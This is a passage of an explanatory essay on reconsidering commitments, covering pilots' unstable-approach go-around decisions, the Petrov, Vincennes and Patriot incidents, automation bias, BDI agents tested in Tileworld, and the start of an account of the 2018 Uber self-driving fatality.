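| Influence of company pressure to land (1–4) | 1.27 | 1.25* |
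| Influence of reluctance to handle the demands of a go-around (1–4) | 1.44 | 1.63 |
| They should not have made the decision they did (1–6) | 1.43 | 4.15 |

*No statistically reliable difference.

By far the largest difference before the decision is in how risky the approach seemed. The approaches that ended in landings may have been less risky. Pilots were randomly assigned which kind of event to recall, but that did not make the events alike. Those who recalled going around reported wind shear, poor visibility and contaminated runways more often. The events had also happened about three years earlier on average, and pilots who know that they landed safely may remember less danger than they felt.

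One explanation for plan continuation is that the cues change gradually. An approach can drift out of limits in steps so small that no single moment seems to require a new decision. Blajev and Curtis write that in most crews that continued, nobody decided to; it just happened. Their own survey fits this poorly. Of the pilots randomly assigned to recall continuing, 59% said they had made the decision, and 85% said the aircraft was already unstable at the height where the rule requires a check. Gradual drift doesn't explain why they continued past that check, though it may explain how the approach became unstable.

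Another explanation is that after half an hour of preparing to land, people may not want to waste the work. That sunk effort should not affect the decision, because it can't be recovered either way, but the effort still to come should, since a go-around means a busy climb and a second approach. People in the handle experiments likewise reversed less often when reversing meant a longer detour. The pilots rated only the effort to come, which they said had little influence, so their ratings don't show whether sunk effort mattered.

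There is more evidence for social pressure, although pilots did not rate it highly either. They may underestimate it or be reluctant to admit to it. Of the pilots who went around, 56% recalled someone prompting the crew to do so, compared with 13% of those who continued. Companies add to the pressure by doing little about crews who continue. Fewer than half of the pilots said their airline reprimanded crews for landing from an unstable approach. Of 128 airline managers in a companion survey, only 34 would estimate how often crews across the industry obeyed the rule, and their average estimate was 20%.

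Continuing to land may also often be reasonable. Go-arounds carry risks too, and pilots reported that one in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's limits. Blajev and Curtis accept that a crew should go around only when landing would be more dangerous, and that current rules cover many very low-risk approaches.

A rough calculation shows how that can be true of most single approaches while the rule still makes sense for an airline. In the Foundation's data, 48% of landing excursions followed an unstable approach. If about 3.6% of all landings follow an unstable approach, such a landing is some 25 times as likely to end in an excursion as one from a stable approach. A Boeing count of overruns alone gives a ratio of about 13. Both ratios are approximate because they combine different data sets. If one in a million landings from a stable approach ends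 in an excursion, the 25-fold ratio implies about one in 40,000 from an unstable approach. A short-haul pilot who makes 80 landings a month would land from an unstable approach about 35 times a year, and could expect those landings to result in one excursion in more than a thousand years.

Pilots therefore cannot learn the risk from their own landings. Each safe landing makes the rule seem too strict, even without the confirmation bias seen in the laboratory. Yet pilots who recalled continuing tended to agree that they should have decided otherwise, though often they reassessed the decision only after they had landed.

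### Checkpoints, spoken calls and automatic alerts

A fixed height and a list of criteria are evidently not enough to make crews go around, since airlines had both when 95–97% of crews on unstable approaches were continuing. Blajev and Curtis propose a rule that pilots would find more credible. Crews would check the configuration at 1,000 feet and full stability at 500, but would have to go around only if still unstable at 300. They based the 300-foot limit on a worst case in which the aircraft is descending at 1,500 feet per minute with its engines idling. The engines may take eight seconds to produce enough power to climb, during which the aircraft loses 200 feet, leaving it 100 feet above the ground. The project's reviewers asked for a trial in normal operations before the Foundation adopted the change.

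They also want pilots to speak at every checkpoint. Many existing calls are conditional, so a pilot says "speed" only when the speed is wrong. Silence may mean that all is well, that the other pilot has missed the problem, or that a junior pilot is afraid to mention it. Under the proposal, the pilot who is not flying would say "stabilised" or "not stabilised" on every approach, and would repeat a warning until the crew had fixed the problem or gone around. The difference in prompting, 56% against 13%, fits this idea but does not prove it, because pilots are more likely to speak up when an approach looks worse.

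Automatic alerts sound even when a pilot is unwilling to speak up. Honeywell's SmartLanding monitors the approach angle, speed and flaps, and announces "Unstable, Unstable" by 300 feet if they are wrong. An Airbus system compares the aircraft's energy with the runway available and warns the crew at 400 and 200 feet if the runway is too short. These systems keep checking whether the landing should continue after the pilots have committed to it, which is the opposite of what the common answer would predict. Blajev and Curtis think such alerts could be the most effective remedy. Their evidence is mainly how crews respond to similar warnings about terrain, which is weaker than a comparison of go-around rates with and without the alerts.

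## Air-defence crews and missile warnings: 1983, 1988 and 2003

An automatic cockpit alert helps when it is correct and the pilots heed it. Air-defence crews also have to notice when their equipment is wrong, often within a few minutes. In 1983 a Soviet officer rejected a false warning of nuclear attack. In 1988 the crew of an American warship shot down an airliner that the ship's radar was tracking correctly. In 2003 American missile batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft that the batteries' computers had classified as missiles.

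### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers in a bunker near Moscow reported a ballistic missile approaching from the United States, then four more. The warnings came from Oko, a new network of satellites that watched for launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, an engineer and lieutenant colonel in the Soviet Air Defence Forces, was supposed to notify his superiors of any attack, and Soviet strategy called for immediate retaliation. He judged the warnings false. Investigators later traced them to a rare alignment between the satellites and sunlight on high clouds.

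Petrov gave three reasons for judging the alarm false. He had been trained to expect a massive American first strike, so five missiles made no sense as an opening. He also did not fully trust the new satellites, and ground radar had shown nothing after several minutes. None of these reasons came from the satellite readings. Oko, the satellite system, reported launches and a level of reliability, but it could not report that it was faulty. Petrov supplied that explanation himself, which makes his decision a case of model revision.

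His first reason, the small number of missiles, was probably the best. If a real first strike would begin with five or fewer missiles only one time in 100, while a malfunction would show five or fewer nine times in ten, the number of missiles alone favours a malfunction by 90 to 1. The lack of radar detections was weaker evidence than it sounds. Soviet ground radar could not detect missiles beyond the horizon, and a missile from the United States takes about half an hour to arrive, so the radar would have shown nothing for the first several minutes even in a real attack.

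Petrov was also right to give the four later warnings little weight, because a fault that produces one false warning can easily produce five. This reasoning is risky, though, because someone who believes the system is broken can dismiss anything it reports. Petrov needed evidence from a separate source, and he waited for the radar to provide it.

He never committed to reporting the attack that the warning system indicated, so strictly speaking he had no commitment to reconsider. He later called his judgment a 50-50 guess at best. If so, he required far better than even odds of a real attack before reporting one, which is sensible when the report might start something irreversible.

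It is less clear that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, because nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. Accounts differ even on whether he told them about the alarm. Other people would still have had to decide whether to launch. Russia's mission to the United Nations stated in 2006 that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States could have used nuclear weapons on the data of a single system, without confirmation from others such as ground radar, though the mission had an obvious interest in making Russia's forces sound safe. Bruce Blair, an expert on Cold War nuclear strategy, said the Soviet system was then geared to expect an attack and to retaliate very quickly. Less than four weeks before the alarm, the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard.

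### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both civilian and military aircraft. The ship's Aegis combat system combined a powerful radar with computers that tracked many targets at once. About seven minutes after the radar first detected the airliner, two of the ship's missiles hit it, killing all 290 people on board.

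Aegis recorded its data on tape, so the official inquiry could compare the recordings with what the crew remembered. Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, established that the aircraft climbed steadily inside its assigned airway until the missiles hit it. Several of the crew remembered a descent:

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude recorded by Aegis (feet) | What members of the crew recalled |
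|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 feet, the highest that one operator remembered |
| 15 | 11,000 | 11,000 feet (one operator); 7,700 feet (another) |
| 12 | 12,370 | A report that the aircraft had dropped by 5,000–6,000 feet |
| 10, at launch | 12,950 | 10,000 feet and falling; 7,800 feet; 6,000–7,000 feet |

The ship's own report after the incident gave 7,800 feet, descending, at 445 knots. Aegis had recorded about 380 knots. The aircraft passed through 7,800 feet only as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit, so some of the crew may have remembered a reading from after the attack as one from before it. That mistake cannot explain the whole error, because the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed on data about the target, was already reporting a descent before the captain fired. Three others supported him, although the inquiry could not tell whether they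 had reached that conclusion independently.

The crew first took the airliner for a fighter because of a single transponder reading. Aircraft carry transponders that answer a coded radio query, a method called *identification friend or foe* (IFF). The airliner gave only a Mode III reply, which any aircraft can send. About three minutes after take-off, an operator also saw a Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had selected the airliner as it left the airport, but the area his equipment queried did not move with it. Almost 90 seconds later, that area still covered the airport, where a military aircraft on the ground could have answered. When the coordinator queried the airliner again, he got only Mode III. By then several people had heard "F-14" over the ship's internal circuits, and another operator had labelled the airliner an F-14 on the large screen.

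Fogarty took advice from a navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who called the coordinator's error "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once he was convinced he was tracking an F-14, he unconsciously distorted the data to fit. This goes further than pilots' plan continuation or the confirmation bias in the dot experiments, because the coordinator reported the opposite of what his display showed. The inquiry also allowed for simpler explanations. He may have read out distances, which really were falling, and been misheard as giving altitudes, or he may have confused the two numbers himself.

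The displays made such a mistake easy. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time, so the crew had to compare successive numbers on a small readout to check for a descent. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested that the navy consider adding a simple "ascending" or "descending" indicator. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the planned changes included modified displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators.

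The captain, Will Rogers, did reconsider. He had told his superiors that he would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away, but he held off at that range because the ship had detected none of the radar signals a fighter might emit. An officer had also called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers had raised a hand to acknowledge him. At the aircraft's speed, waiting until 10 miles gave him about another minute and a half. The extra time did not improve his decision, because the reports that reached him in the last 20 to 30 seconds were the false reports of a descent.

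Some of the correct evidence was also much weaker than the crew thought. The ship had radioed repeated warnings, and Rogers took the lack of an answer as a sign of hostility. But airliners do not normally carry radios for the military distress frequency, and Fogarty thought the pilot probably wasn't listening to the civilian one because he was busy with the climb and air traffic control. An innocent pilot was therefore nearly as likely to stay silent as a hostile one, which means that silence had a likelihood ratio close to 1 in Wald's test and should hardly have changed the odds.

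Operators also suspected the aircraft from early on, designating it "unknown, assumed enemy" soon after it left Bandar Abbas. Crowe wrote that the captain had every right to suspect it until someone proved otherwise. Yet ten civilian flights were due to leave the same airport that day. Flight 655 left 27 minutes late, which made it harder to match with the crew's timetable.

The officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about whether the false report of a descent mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. He censured the captain's air-warfare adviser for passing it on without checking the readout in front of him. The adviser had testified that he "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Crowe doubted that one more piece of information would have been decisive, since an aircraft nine miles away at 13,000 feet could still have attacked.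 The Secretary of Defense withdrew the censure on Crowe's recommendation. Fogarty found no negligence but concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the information in the ship's computers.

Outside critics were harsher. David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS Sides, wrote in the US Naval Institute's *Proceedings* in 1989 that the Vincennes had shown little restraint in the month before the shootdown. His crew had tracked the same airliner, and he had judged it harmless because of its course, its lack of radar signals, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, and past experience. Carlson's task was easier, since the aircraft wasn't flying towards his ship and he wasn't in a gun battle. In 1992 Crowe acknowledged on television that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters, although its crew had claimed in radio warnings to be in international waters.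 That weakens the defence that events forced the captain to decide in a hurry, because the ship's pursuit of the gunboats had helped put him in that position.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The crew of the Vincennes got the altitude wrong even though the ship's computers had it right. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews had to deal with computers that were wrong.

Patriot is a mobile system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its computer compares the speed, height and path of each object on radar with stored profiles, and labels it on the operators' screens as an aircraft or a particular kind of missile. In one mode, an operator must order each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires at objects that meet its criteria unless an operator intervenes. In both modes, the operators see only symbols and numbers, so to veto a launch they need some reason to doubt the label.

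On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew therefore thought that they were the target. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, which summarises the RAF inquiry, identified several causes:

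- **Classification:** the stored criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad, because they had to cover many types from around the world.
- **Identification:** the Tornado did not answer the battery's IFF query, probably because of a power failure that its crew could not see.
- **Communications:** the battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew had only a limited picture of the air traffic around them.
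- **Training:** the crew had learned to react quickly and to trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats more than spotting false alarms.

FlightGlobal (2004) described the battery as operating in "autonomous mode", meaning that it was working without its normal links to headquarters. People still made the decision to fire. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command's investigation concluded that the crew fired believing they were defending themselves, and it attributed the misidentification to the transponder. But the British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

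Sources disagree about how long the crew had. ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US policy group) gives less than ten seconds from detection to impact. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute to decide whether to fire, and its figure deserves more weight because it comes from the inquiry itself. The inquiry also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, the crew might not have survived the wait, and they had little information to distinguish the two cases.

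After this accident, the US Army told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that firing would require a deliberate human step. On 2 April a Patriot system classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. An officer called the tactical director ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. ARI, drawing on *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the army, explains that this change automatically set off the engagement. Hawley wrote that the director "either did not know that, or he did not remember". The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

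The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software. This made sense for the heavy missile attacks its designers had in mind, but the skies over Iraq were full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also criticised poor IFF performance and the lack of links between Patriot and other sensors. The board called the problem behind the shootdowns "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

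The reliability of a missile warning depends on the mix of aircraft and missiles, just as it depended on the starting odds in the sensor example. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign. According to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles. Suppose the computer recognised every missile and mistook a friendly aircraft for one only once in 10,000 sorties. It would have produced about four false missile warnings and nine real ones, so almost a third of its warnings would have been wrong. A crew would have had good reason to doubt any particular warning, even though the computer was right about 99.99% of aircraft.

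### Automation bias and the operator's veto

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation, or to assume all is well when it gives no warning, without checking other evidence. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who flew a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored the gauges and recommended actions. The computer was usually right but sometimes failed. When it missed an event, people with the computer responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only the gauges. When it recommended the wrong action, people followed it about 65% of the time, even though accurate gauges in front of them contradicted it.

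These people were not trained crews, and mistakes in the simulator did no harm, so the percentages may not apply to a missile battery. They also had accurate evidence against the computer's recommendation, which the crew who shot down the Tornado lacked. That crew had been trained to trust the system, which may well have encouraged automation bias. A perfectly sceptical crew might have waited, but they would have seen the same missile symbol, missing IFF reply and incomplete picture of air traffic, none of which identified the aircraft as a Tornado.

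The Vincennes incident is a poor example of automation bias, though people often use it as one. The captain's adviser trusted his colleagues over the machine, when he would have done better to trust the machine. Trusting a machine too little and trusting it too much call for almost opposite remedies. A general warning to be more sceptical of computers might have helped a Patriot crew, but it could have made matters worse on the Vincennes.

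A common proposal is to guarantee people more time. In ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, Jacqueline Viteznik calls for at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. She relies partly on studies of drivers taking over from automated cars, who need at least about three seconds to form a minimal understanding of the situation and benefit from extra time up to about seven. Five seconds is a reasonable minimum for noticing that something is wrong, but it would have changed little in these cases, because Rogers had more than three minutes and, by the British account, the Patriot crew had about one minute. The proposal also exempts systems that intercept incoming munitions, for which any delay could be fatal. The crew that shot down the Tornado believed they were intercepting such a weapon, so the misclassification that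 caused the accident would also have exempted them from the delay.

Viteznik accepts that time is not enough without good displays and training. To use a veto well, operators also need evidence independent of the classification under review, such as data from a second radar or a link to air traffic control. They need to know which of their actions will fire the weapon, as the loss of the F/A-18 showed.

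### What one famous success can show

The Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, by Eric Jensen and Carolyn Sharp, uses the 1983 alarm to argue that people should be able to intervene in the decisions of autonomous weapons. But Jensen and Sharp recognise that commanders will use these systems because they are faster and more accurate than people, and that people will hesitate to overrule them for the same reason. Petrov's example shows that a person can overcome this hesitation, but not how often people do.

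Petrov also had advantages that the other crews lacked. As an engineer, he had reasons to doubt the satellites that were independent of their readings, and he had a clear idea of what a real attack should look like. Radar would eventually provide an independent check. Rogers also had independent evidence in the ship's altitude data, but the people who relayed it to him had misread it. The Patriot crew had a veto but almost no information to base it on. These differences in information could account for much of the contrast between Petrov's decision and theirs, even if they were all equally willing to reconsider.

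Selection bias makes the comparison even less reliable. Petrov's story became famous because he was right and the stakes were enormous, and the shootdowns became famous because people died. Far fewer people hear about an operator who passes on a false alarm that a superior then dismisses, or about a crew who correctly decide not to fire. Estimating how often people reassess would require counting all such cases, including the uneventful ones.

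Partial counts suggest that false warnings and harmless aircraft were common. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported in 1980 that American warning staff had met 147 times in eighteen months to evaluate possible missile threats, none of which was an attack. In the Gulf, at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one air traffic control centre in a single week of July 1988. A month before the Vincennes fired, another American warship, USS Halyburton, repeatedly challenged a British Airways flight that was landing at Dubai. The pilot answered and turned as instructed, which led to a near miss with another airliner.

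## Simulated agents that reconsider always, sometimes or never

In a simulation, a researcher can count every case and measure how often reassessment helps, which famous incidents can't show. Around 1990, computer scientists began building simple software agents with an adjustable setting for how willing they were to reconsider. They ran these agents many times in the same artificial world and compared the scores. The idea behind the setting came from a philosopher writing mainly about people.

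### Why plans resist reconsideration

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman (1992) gives two reasons why people decide before the moment of action. Deliberation takes time, which may be short when that moment comes, and people need to coordinate with others and with their own other activities. His example is a flight home to San Francisco on Sunday. Once he has settled on it, he can work out how to reach the airport and turn down anything that clashes, and his spouse can arrange to meet him. None of this works if he keeps reconsidering the flight. Plans are therefore useful only if people tend not to reconsider them, to some extent even when new information arrives.

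People can therefore reasonably carry out a plan that it would have been equally reasonable to drop if they had reconsidered. Hinchman (2017) asks how this is possible, since it seems that the view of the person acting now should count. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report, which gives no general reason to act once the view behind it turns out to be wrong. Bratman (2016) himself asked in later lectures why sticking to a plan is not "a kind of bad faith".

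His 1992 answer starts from the drawbacks of reconsidering. Suppose someone has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and learns on the way that a string quartet is also playing. They might switch to the quartet if they reconsidered, but reconsidering takes time and may unsettle other plans that depend on the theatre. If the quartet is only slightly better, they do better by their own standards if they carry on without thinking about it.

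People can't work out each time whether reconsidering would be worth it, because that would itself take deliberation. They rely on habits that make them notice some changes and ignore others. Bratman judges such a habit by its long-run results. If the habit is good, a person who follows it acts reasonably even when reconsidering would have led to a better result.

The answer is much weaker for someone who has already thought again and can see that switching is better. Carrying on because the habit is good in general would then resemble what the philosopher J. J. C. Smart called "rule-worship", obeying a rule even when breaking it would plainly do more good. Bratman tries to avoid this charge by restricting his account to cases where people carry on without deliberating. He conjectures that the restriction may be unnecessary for someone designing an artificial agent. A designer chooses one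 policy for all the situations an agent will meet, and can accept some bad outcomes to get better results overall. Airlines make a similar choice when they tell pilots not to reject a take-off above V1.

### The belief-desire-intention loop

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned the argument into a software design. In their design, a *compatibility filter* quickly checks each new option and discards those that clash with the agent's existing plans. An agent that plans to spend all its cash on lunch would not consider buying a book with cash. A second mechanism, the *filter override*, lets a clashing option through if it meets conditions the designer set in advance. The agent then weighs the option against its plan and may still keep the plan.

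The designer has to choose how sensitive the override should be. If every unexpected event triggers it, the plans no longer save the agent any reasoning. If too few events trigger it, the agent misses important changes. The reversal threshold in the sensor example involved a similar trade-off, but a false alarm there interrupted a correct action, while here it may only waste reasoning time.

Designs of this kind have *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) architectures. The beliefs are the program's information about the world, the desires are the outcomes it could pursue, and the intentions are those it has committed to. Schut and Wooldridge (2001), in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, set out the control loop, which in outline runs as follows:

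1. Take a new reading of the world and update the beliefs.
2. **Decide whether to reconsider the intentions.**
3. If so, list the options, choose among them, and make a new plan if the old one no longer fits.
4. Carry out the next action in the plan and return to step 1.

The agent's *reconsideration policy* is the rule that settles step 2. A *bold* agent never reconsiders until it has finished its plan, and a *cautious* agent reconsiders before every action. Both update their beliefs in every cycle, but new beliefs affect the plan only through step 3, so a bold agent can have the information that its goal has disappeared and still go to where the goal used to be. A programmer can make this agent cautious by changing a single function, although the common answer describes all machines as if they were bold.

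Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque described a policy between these extremes in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990). Under their basic definition, an agent keeps a goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal or that the goal is impossible. They called this kind of commitment fanatical, and added a version in which the agent can also drop the goal when the reason for it no longer holds. For example, someone fetching an umbrella for a friend can stop if the rain stops.

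All these conditions depend on what the agent believes. Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) note in their lecture slides that agents tend to try again when an attempt fails. An agent that can't recognise an impossible goal may therefore keep trying indefinitely. Software agents built on language models often have no explicit rule for dropping a goal.

### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

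To compare such policies, researchers needed a simulated world whose rate of change they could control. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes one in which an agent moves around a grid, avoiding obstacles and pushing tiles into holes to earn points. Objects appear and disappear while it works, at rates the researcher sets. The agent may therefore set off towards a hole that vanishes before it arrives, or pass up a better one that has just opened nearby.

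*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) compared bold and cautious agents in a simplified Tileworld. The usual summary is that bold agents do better when the world changes slowly and cautious agents when it changes quickly. Planning time also matters, because the world keeps changing while an agent plans.

Schut and Wooldridge later ran experiments of the same kind. Their grid was 20 squares on a side, and an agent earned 10 points for reaching a hole, with no tiles to push. It could move one square at a time in any direction, including diagonally, and always planned the fastest route to the nearest hole. The researchers varied two settings:

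- **Dynamism**, from 1 to 80, is the pace of the world relative to the agent. At 28, the world goes through 28 steps for each one of the agent's.
- **Planning cost** is the number of time steps the agent needs to make a plan: 0, 1, 2 or 4.

Each agent's score, called its *effectiveness*, was the number of points it earned divided by the number it could in principle have earned. An agent that earned every possible point would score 1.

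When planning was free, the bold agent did better up to a dynamism of about 28, and the cautious agent did better above that. A hole in this world lasted 600 world steps on average, and a new one appeared about every 150. At a dynamism of 28, the agent can therefore take about 21 steps before a typical hole vanishes, and a new hole opens about every five steps. Two random squares on the grid are about nine moves apart, so at that dynamism at least one new hole will usually appear during a typical trip. A cautious agent can change course for the new hole if it is nearer than the original one.

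The cautious agent suffered most when planning was expensive. The arithmetic for a hole ten moves away shows why:

| Steps needed to make a plan | Steps for a bold agent to arrive | Steps for a cautious agent to arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 11 | 20 |
| 2 | 12 | 30 |
| 4 | 14 | 50 |

The bold agent plans once, while the cautious agent plans again before each move. In the bottom row, the cautious agent spends four-fifths of its time planning. If a typical hole lasts 21 steps, an agent that needs 50 steps to reach it will rarely get there in time.

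In the top row, planning takes no time and both agents take ten steps, so it's unclear why the bold agent does better in a slow world in the published result. Schut and Wooldridge appeal to the intuition that it is better to stick with a plan when little is likely to change. That explains the bold agent's lead only if reconsidering still used some of the cautious agent's time or other resources.

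Pollack, in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, repeated the comparison in a more complex Tileworld. Her agent had to keep itself fuelled, could stockpile tiles as well as fill holes, and scored more when a tile's shape matched the hole. She tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs of each combination.

The most committed agent had a higher average score than the least committed one at every rate of change. The gap was largest at moderate rates of change, where it reached about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, and was not statistically significant in the slowest or fastest world. In the slowest world, an agent usually had time to think, and scores varied widely from run to run. In the fastest, both agents failed at nearly everything. Pollack also found that more commitment brought no further improvement beyond a certain point.

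Pollack's results seem to conflict with the cautious agent's lead above a dynamism of 28, but that lead appeared when planning took no time. In Pollack's world, extra reasoning took time that the agent could have used for acting. The filtering strategy she tested also has an override for options that look important enough, so an agent using it is less rigidly committed than a bold agent. Her rates of change are on a different scale too, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, neither set of experiments supports the idea that a machine should reassess as often as possible.

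### Estimating whether to reconsider

If the best policy depends on how fast the world is changing, a designer who doesn't know that rate in advance can't choose well. Schut and Wooldridge therefore built an *adaptive* agent that chooses as it goes. They treated deliberation as one more action the agent could take, an idea they took from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's work on how programs can manage their own reasoning. Like any other action, deliberation has a value:

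*value of reconsidering = (expected result of the action chosen after thinking − expected result of the current action) − cost of the time spent thinking*

The agent reconsiders if the value is positive and otherwise carries on.

Suppose reconsidering can only leave the plan as it is or replace it with a better one. If *q* is the chance that it finds a better plan, *G* is the average gain when it does, and *c* is the loss from the time it takes, the value of reconsidering is *qG* − *c*. For example, an agent is heading for a distant hole. There is a 25% chance that a nearer hole has opened, which would save it six moves, and reconsidering takes as long as two moves. The value is 0.25 × 6 − 2, or −0.5 moves, so the agent should keep going. If the agent waits twice as long before checking, that chance rises to about 44%. The value is then 0.44 × 6 − 2, or about 0.6 moves, so the agent should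 reconsider.

In the first case, the agent has a one-in-four chance of walking past a better hole and losing four moves overall. When that happens, it would have changed its plan and done better if it had looked. The policy is still better on average, and Bratman gives the same defence of a person who follows a good habit on an unlucky occasion.

The agent has to estimate these quantities without deliberating, because it uses them to decide whether to deliberate. In Tileworld, Schut and Wooldridge used a simple substitute, in which the agent divides the average distance to a square on the grid by the number of holes it expects to have appeared since it last deliberated. The result is a rough estimate of the distance to the nearest new hole. The agent carries on if its current target is closer than that, and otherwise reconsiders.

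Suppose the target is 12 moves away at the start, the average distance is 10, and a new hole appears every three moves:

| Moves made | Distance left to the target | New holes expected | Average distance ÷ new holes | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0.33 | 30 | Carry on |
| 2 | 10 | 0.67 | 15 | Carry on |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 10 | Carry on |
| 4 | 8 | 1.33 | 7.5 | Reconsider |

If a new hole appeared only every 15 moves, the same agent would walk all the way to its target without reconsidering. An agent whose target was three moves away would do the same in either world, because it would arrive before enough new holes were likely to have appeared.

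When planning took no time, the adaptive agent did better than both the bold and the cautious agent at every rate of change. Its lead over the bold agent shrank as planning took longer, and when planning took four time steps, the two were about equally effective, although the adaptive agent made far fewer moves. Schut and Wooldridge conclude that the adaptive agent still did better. Their measure of effectiveness doesn't count moves, but the conclusion is right if moves use up a limited resource, such as a robot's battery charge.

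The adaptive agent reconsidered more often when planning took longer, although the general formula implies that it should reconsider less often. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change while the agent is planning, so it should plan again sooner. That may be part of the reason, but the rule they used in Tileworld also has no term that counts planning time against reconsidering. Under that rule, slower planning only favours reconsidering, because it gives new holes more time to appear.

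### What Tileworld leaves out

Pollack calls Tileworld "highly artificial". She wanted it that way so that she could control the rate of change without the complications of a real task. Some of those complications matter a good deal for operators and for machines outside the laboratory.

In Schut and Wooldridge's experiments, the agent could see the whole grid and its actions always worked. It never had to decide whether a hole was real, as an air-defence crew has to with a missile on a screen. It also received the rate at which holes appeared as a fixed fact. Schut and Wooldridge regarded this as a demanding assumption and planned to have later agents learn the rate for themselves. Tileworld doesn't include anything like a missile launch either. An agent that abandons a hole loses only the moves it has made, so the scores offer little guidance on actions that nobody can undo. (Robots that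 replan while they move have to deal with momentum as well.)

The agents could also easily tell when a plan had failed, because a hole was either there or not. This can be harder in a more complicated simulation, such as the one described in Wray and Laird's *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (2003), where software agents fly virtual military aircraft. An agent counts the enemy and friendly aircraft nearby, then chooses a defensive attack if the enemy has more and an offensive one otherwise. It stores the count because working it out takes several steps of reasoning. If an enemy aircraft then flees and the numbers become equal, the stored count is out of date, and the agent may continue with a defensive attack that its own rules no longer recommend. The "F-14" label on the Vincennes's large screen similarly remained after the transponder reading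 it was based on had gone.

A programmer could write a rule for discarding the count whenever an aircraft leaves. But these agents have more than 450 subtasks, and the programmer would have to anticipate every way a change in one could undermine an assumption in another. Wray and Laird prefer to have the underlying software track the facts each subtask depends on and discard the subtask when those facts change. Either method helps only if the agent detects the change.

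Finally, the goals in these experiments are fixed. Rao and Georgeff's *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, from the early 1990s, illustrates this with a politician named Phil, who must decide whether to stand again for the House of Representatives or run for the Senate. Phil can commission a poll, and the method calculates which choice is best given the result. His beliefs also include the option of retiring, but his goals don't, so the method assigns it no value and never selects it. Repeating the calculation after every poll wouldn't change this, because reconsidering in these systems means choosing again among existing goals, and selecting retirement would require revising the model.

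## The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018: reassessment without memory

In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing the road. The car had reassessed her many times in under six seconds, but it kept discarding her earlier positions. The agents in Tileworld could plan well from a single look at the grid, because a hole stayed where it was until it vanished. A pedestrian moves, so a program has to compare her current position with her earlier ones to predict where she is going.

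Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the northbound side of Mill Avenue at about 10 p.m., where there was no crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's self-driving division had fitted with its own sensors and software. It was travelling in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph (20 metres per second), on its second lap of a test route. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The fullest account of what followed is the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

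### How the software lost track of her

To work out whether an object would get in the car's way, the software went through these steps:

1. Detect the object with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.
2. Classify it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown.
3. Assign it a goal typical of its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally get the goal of continuing along the lane. An unknown object got no goal, and the software assumed it would stay where it was.
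4. Combine the goal with the object's *tracking history*, the record of its earlier positions, to predict its path.
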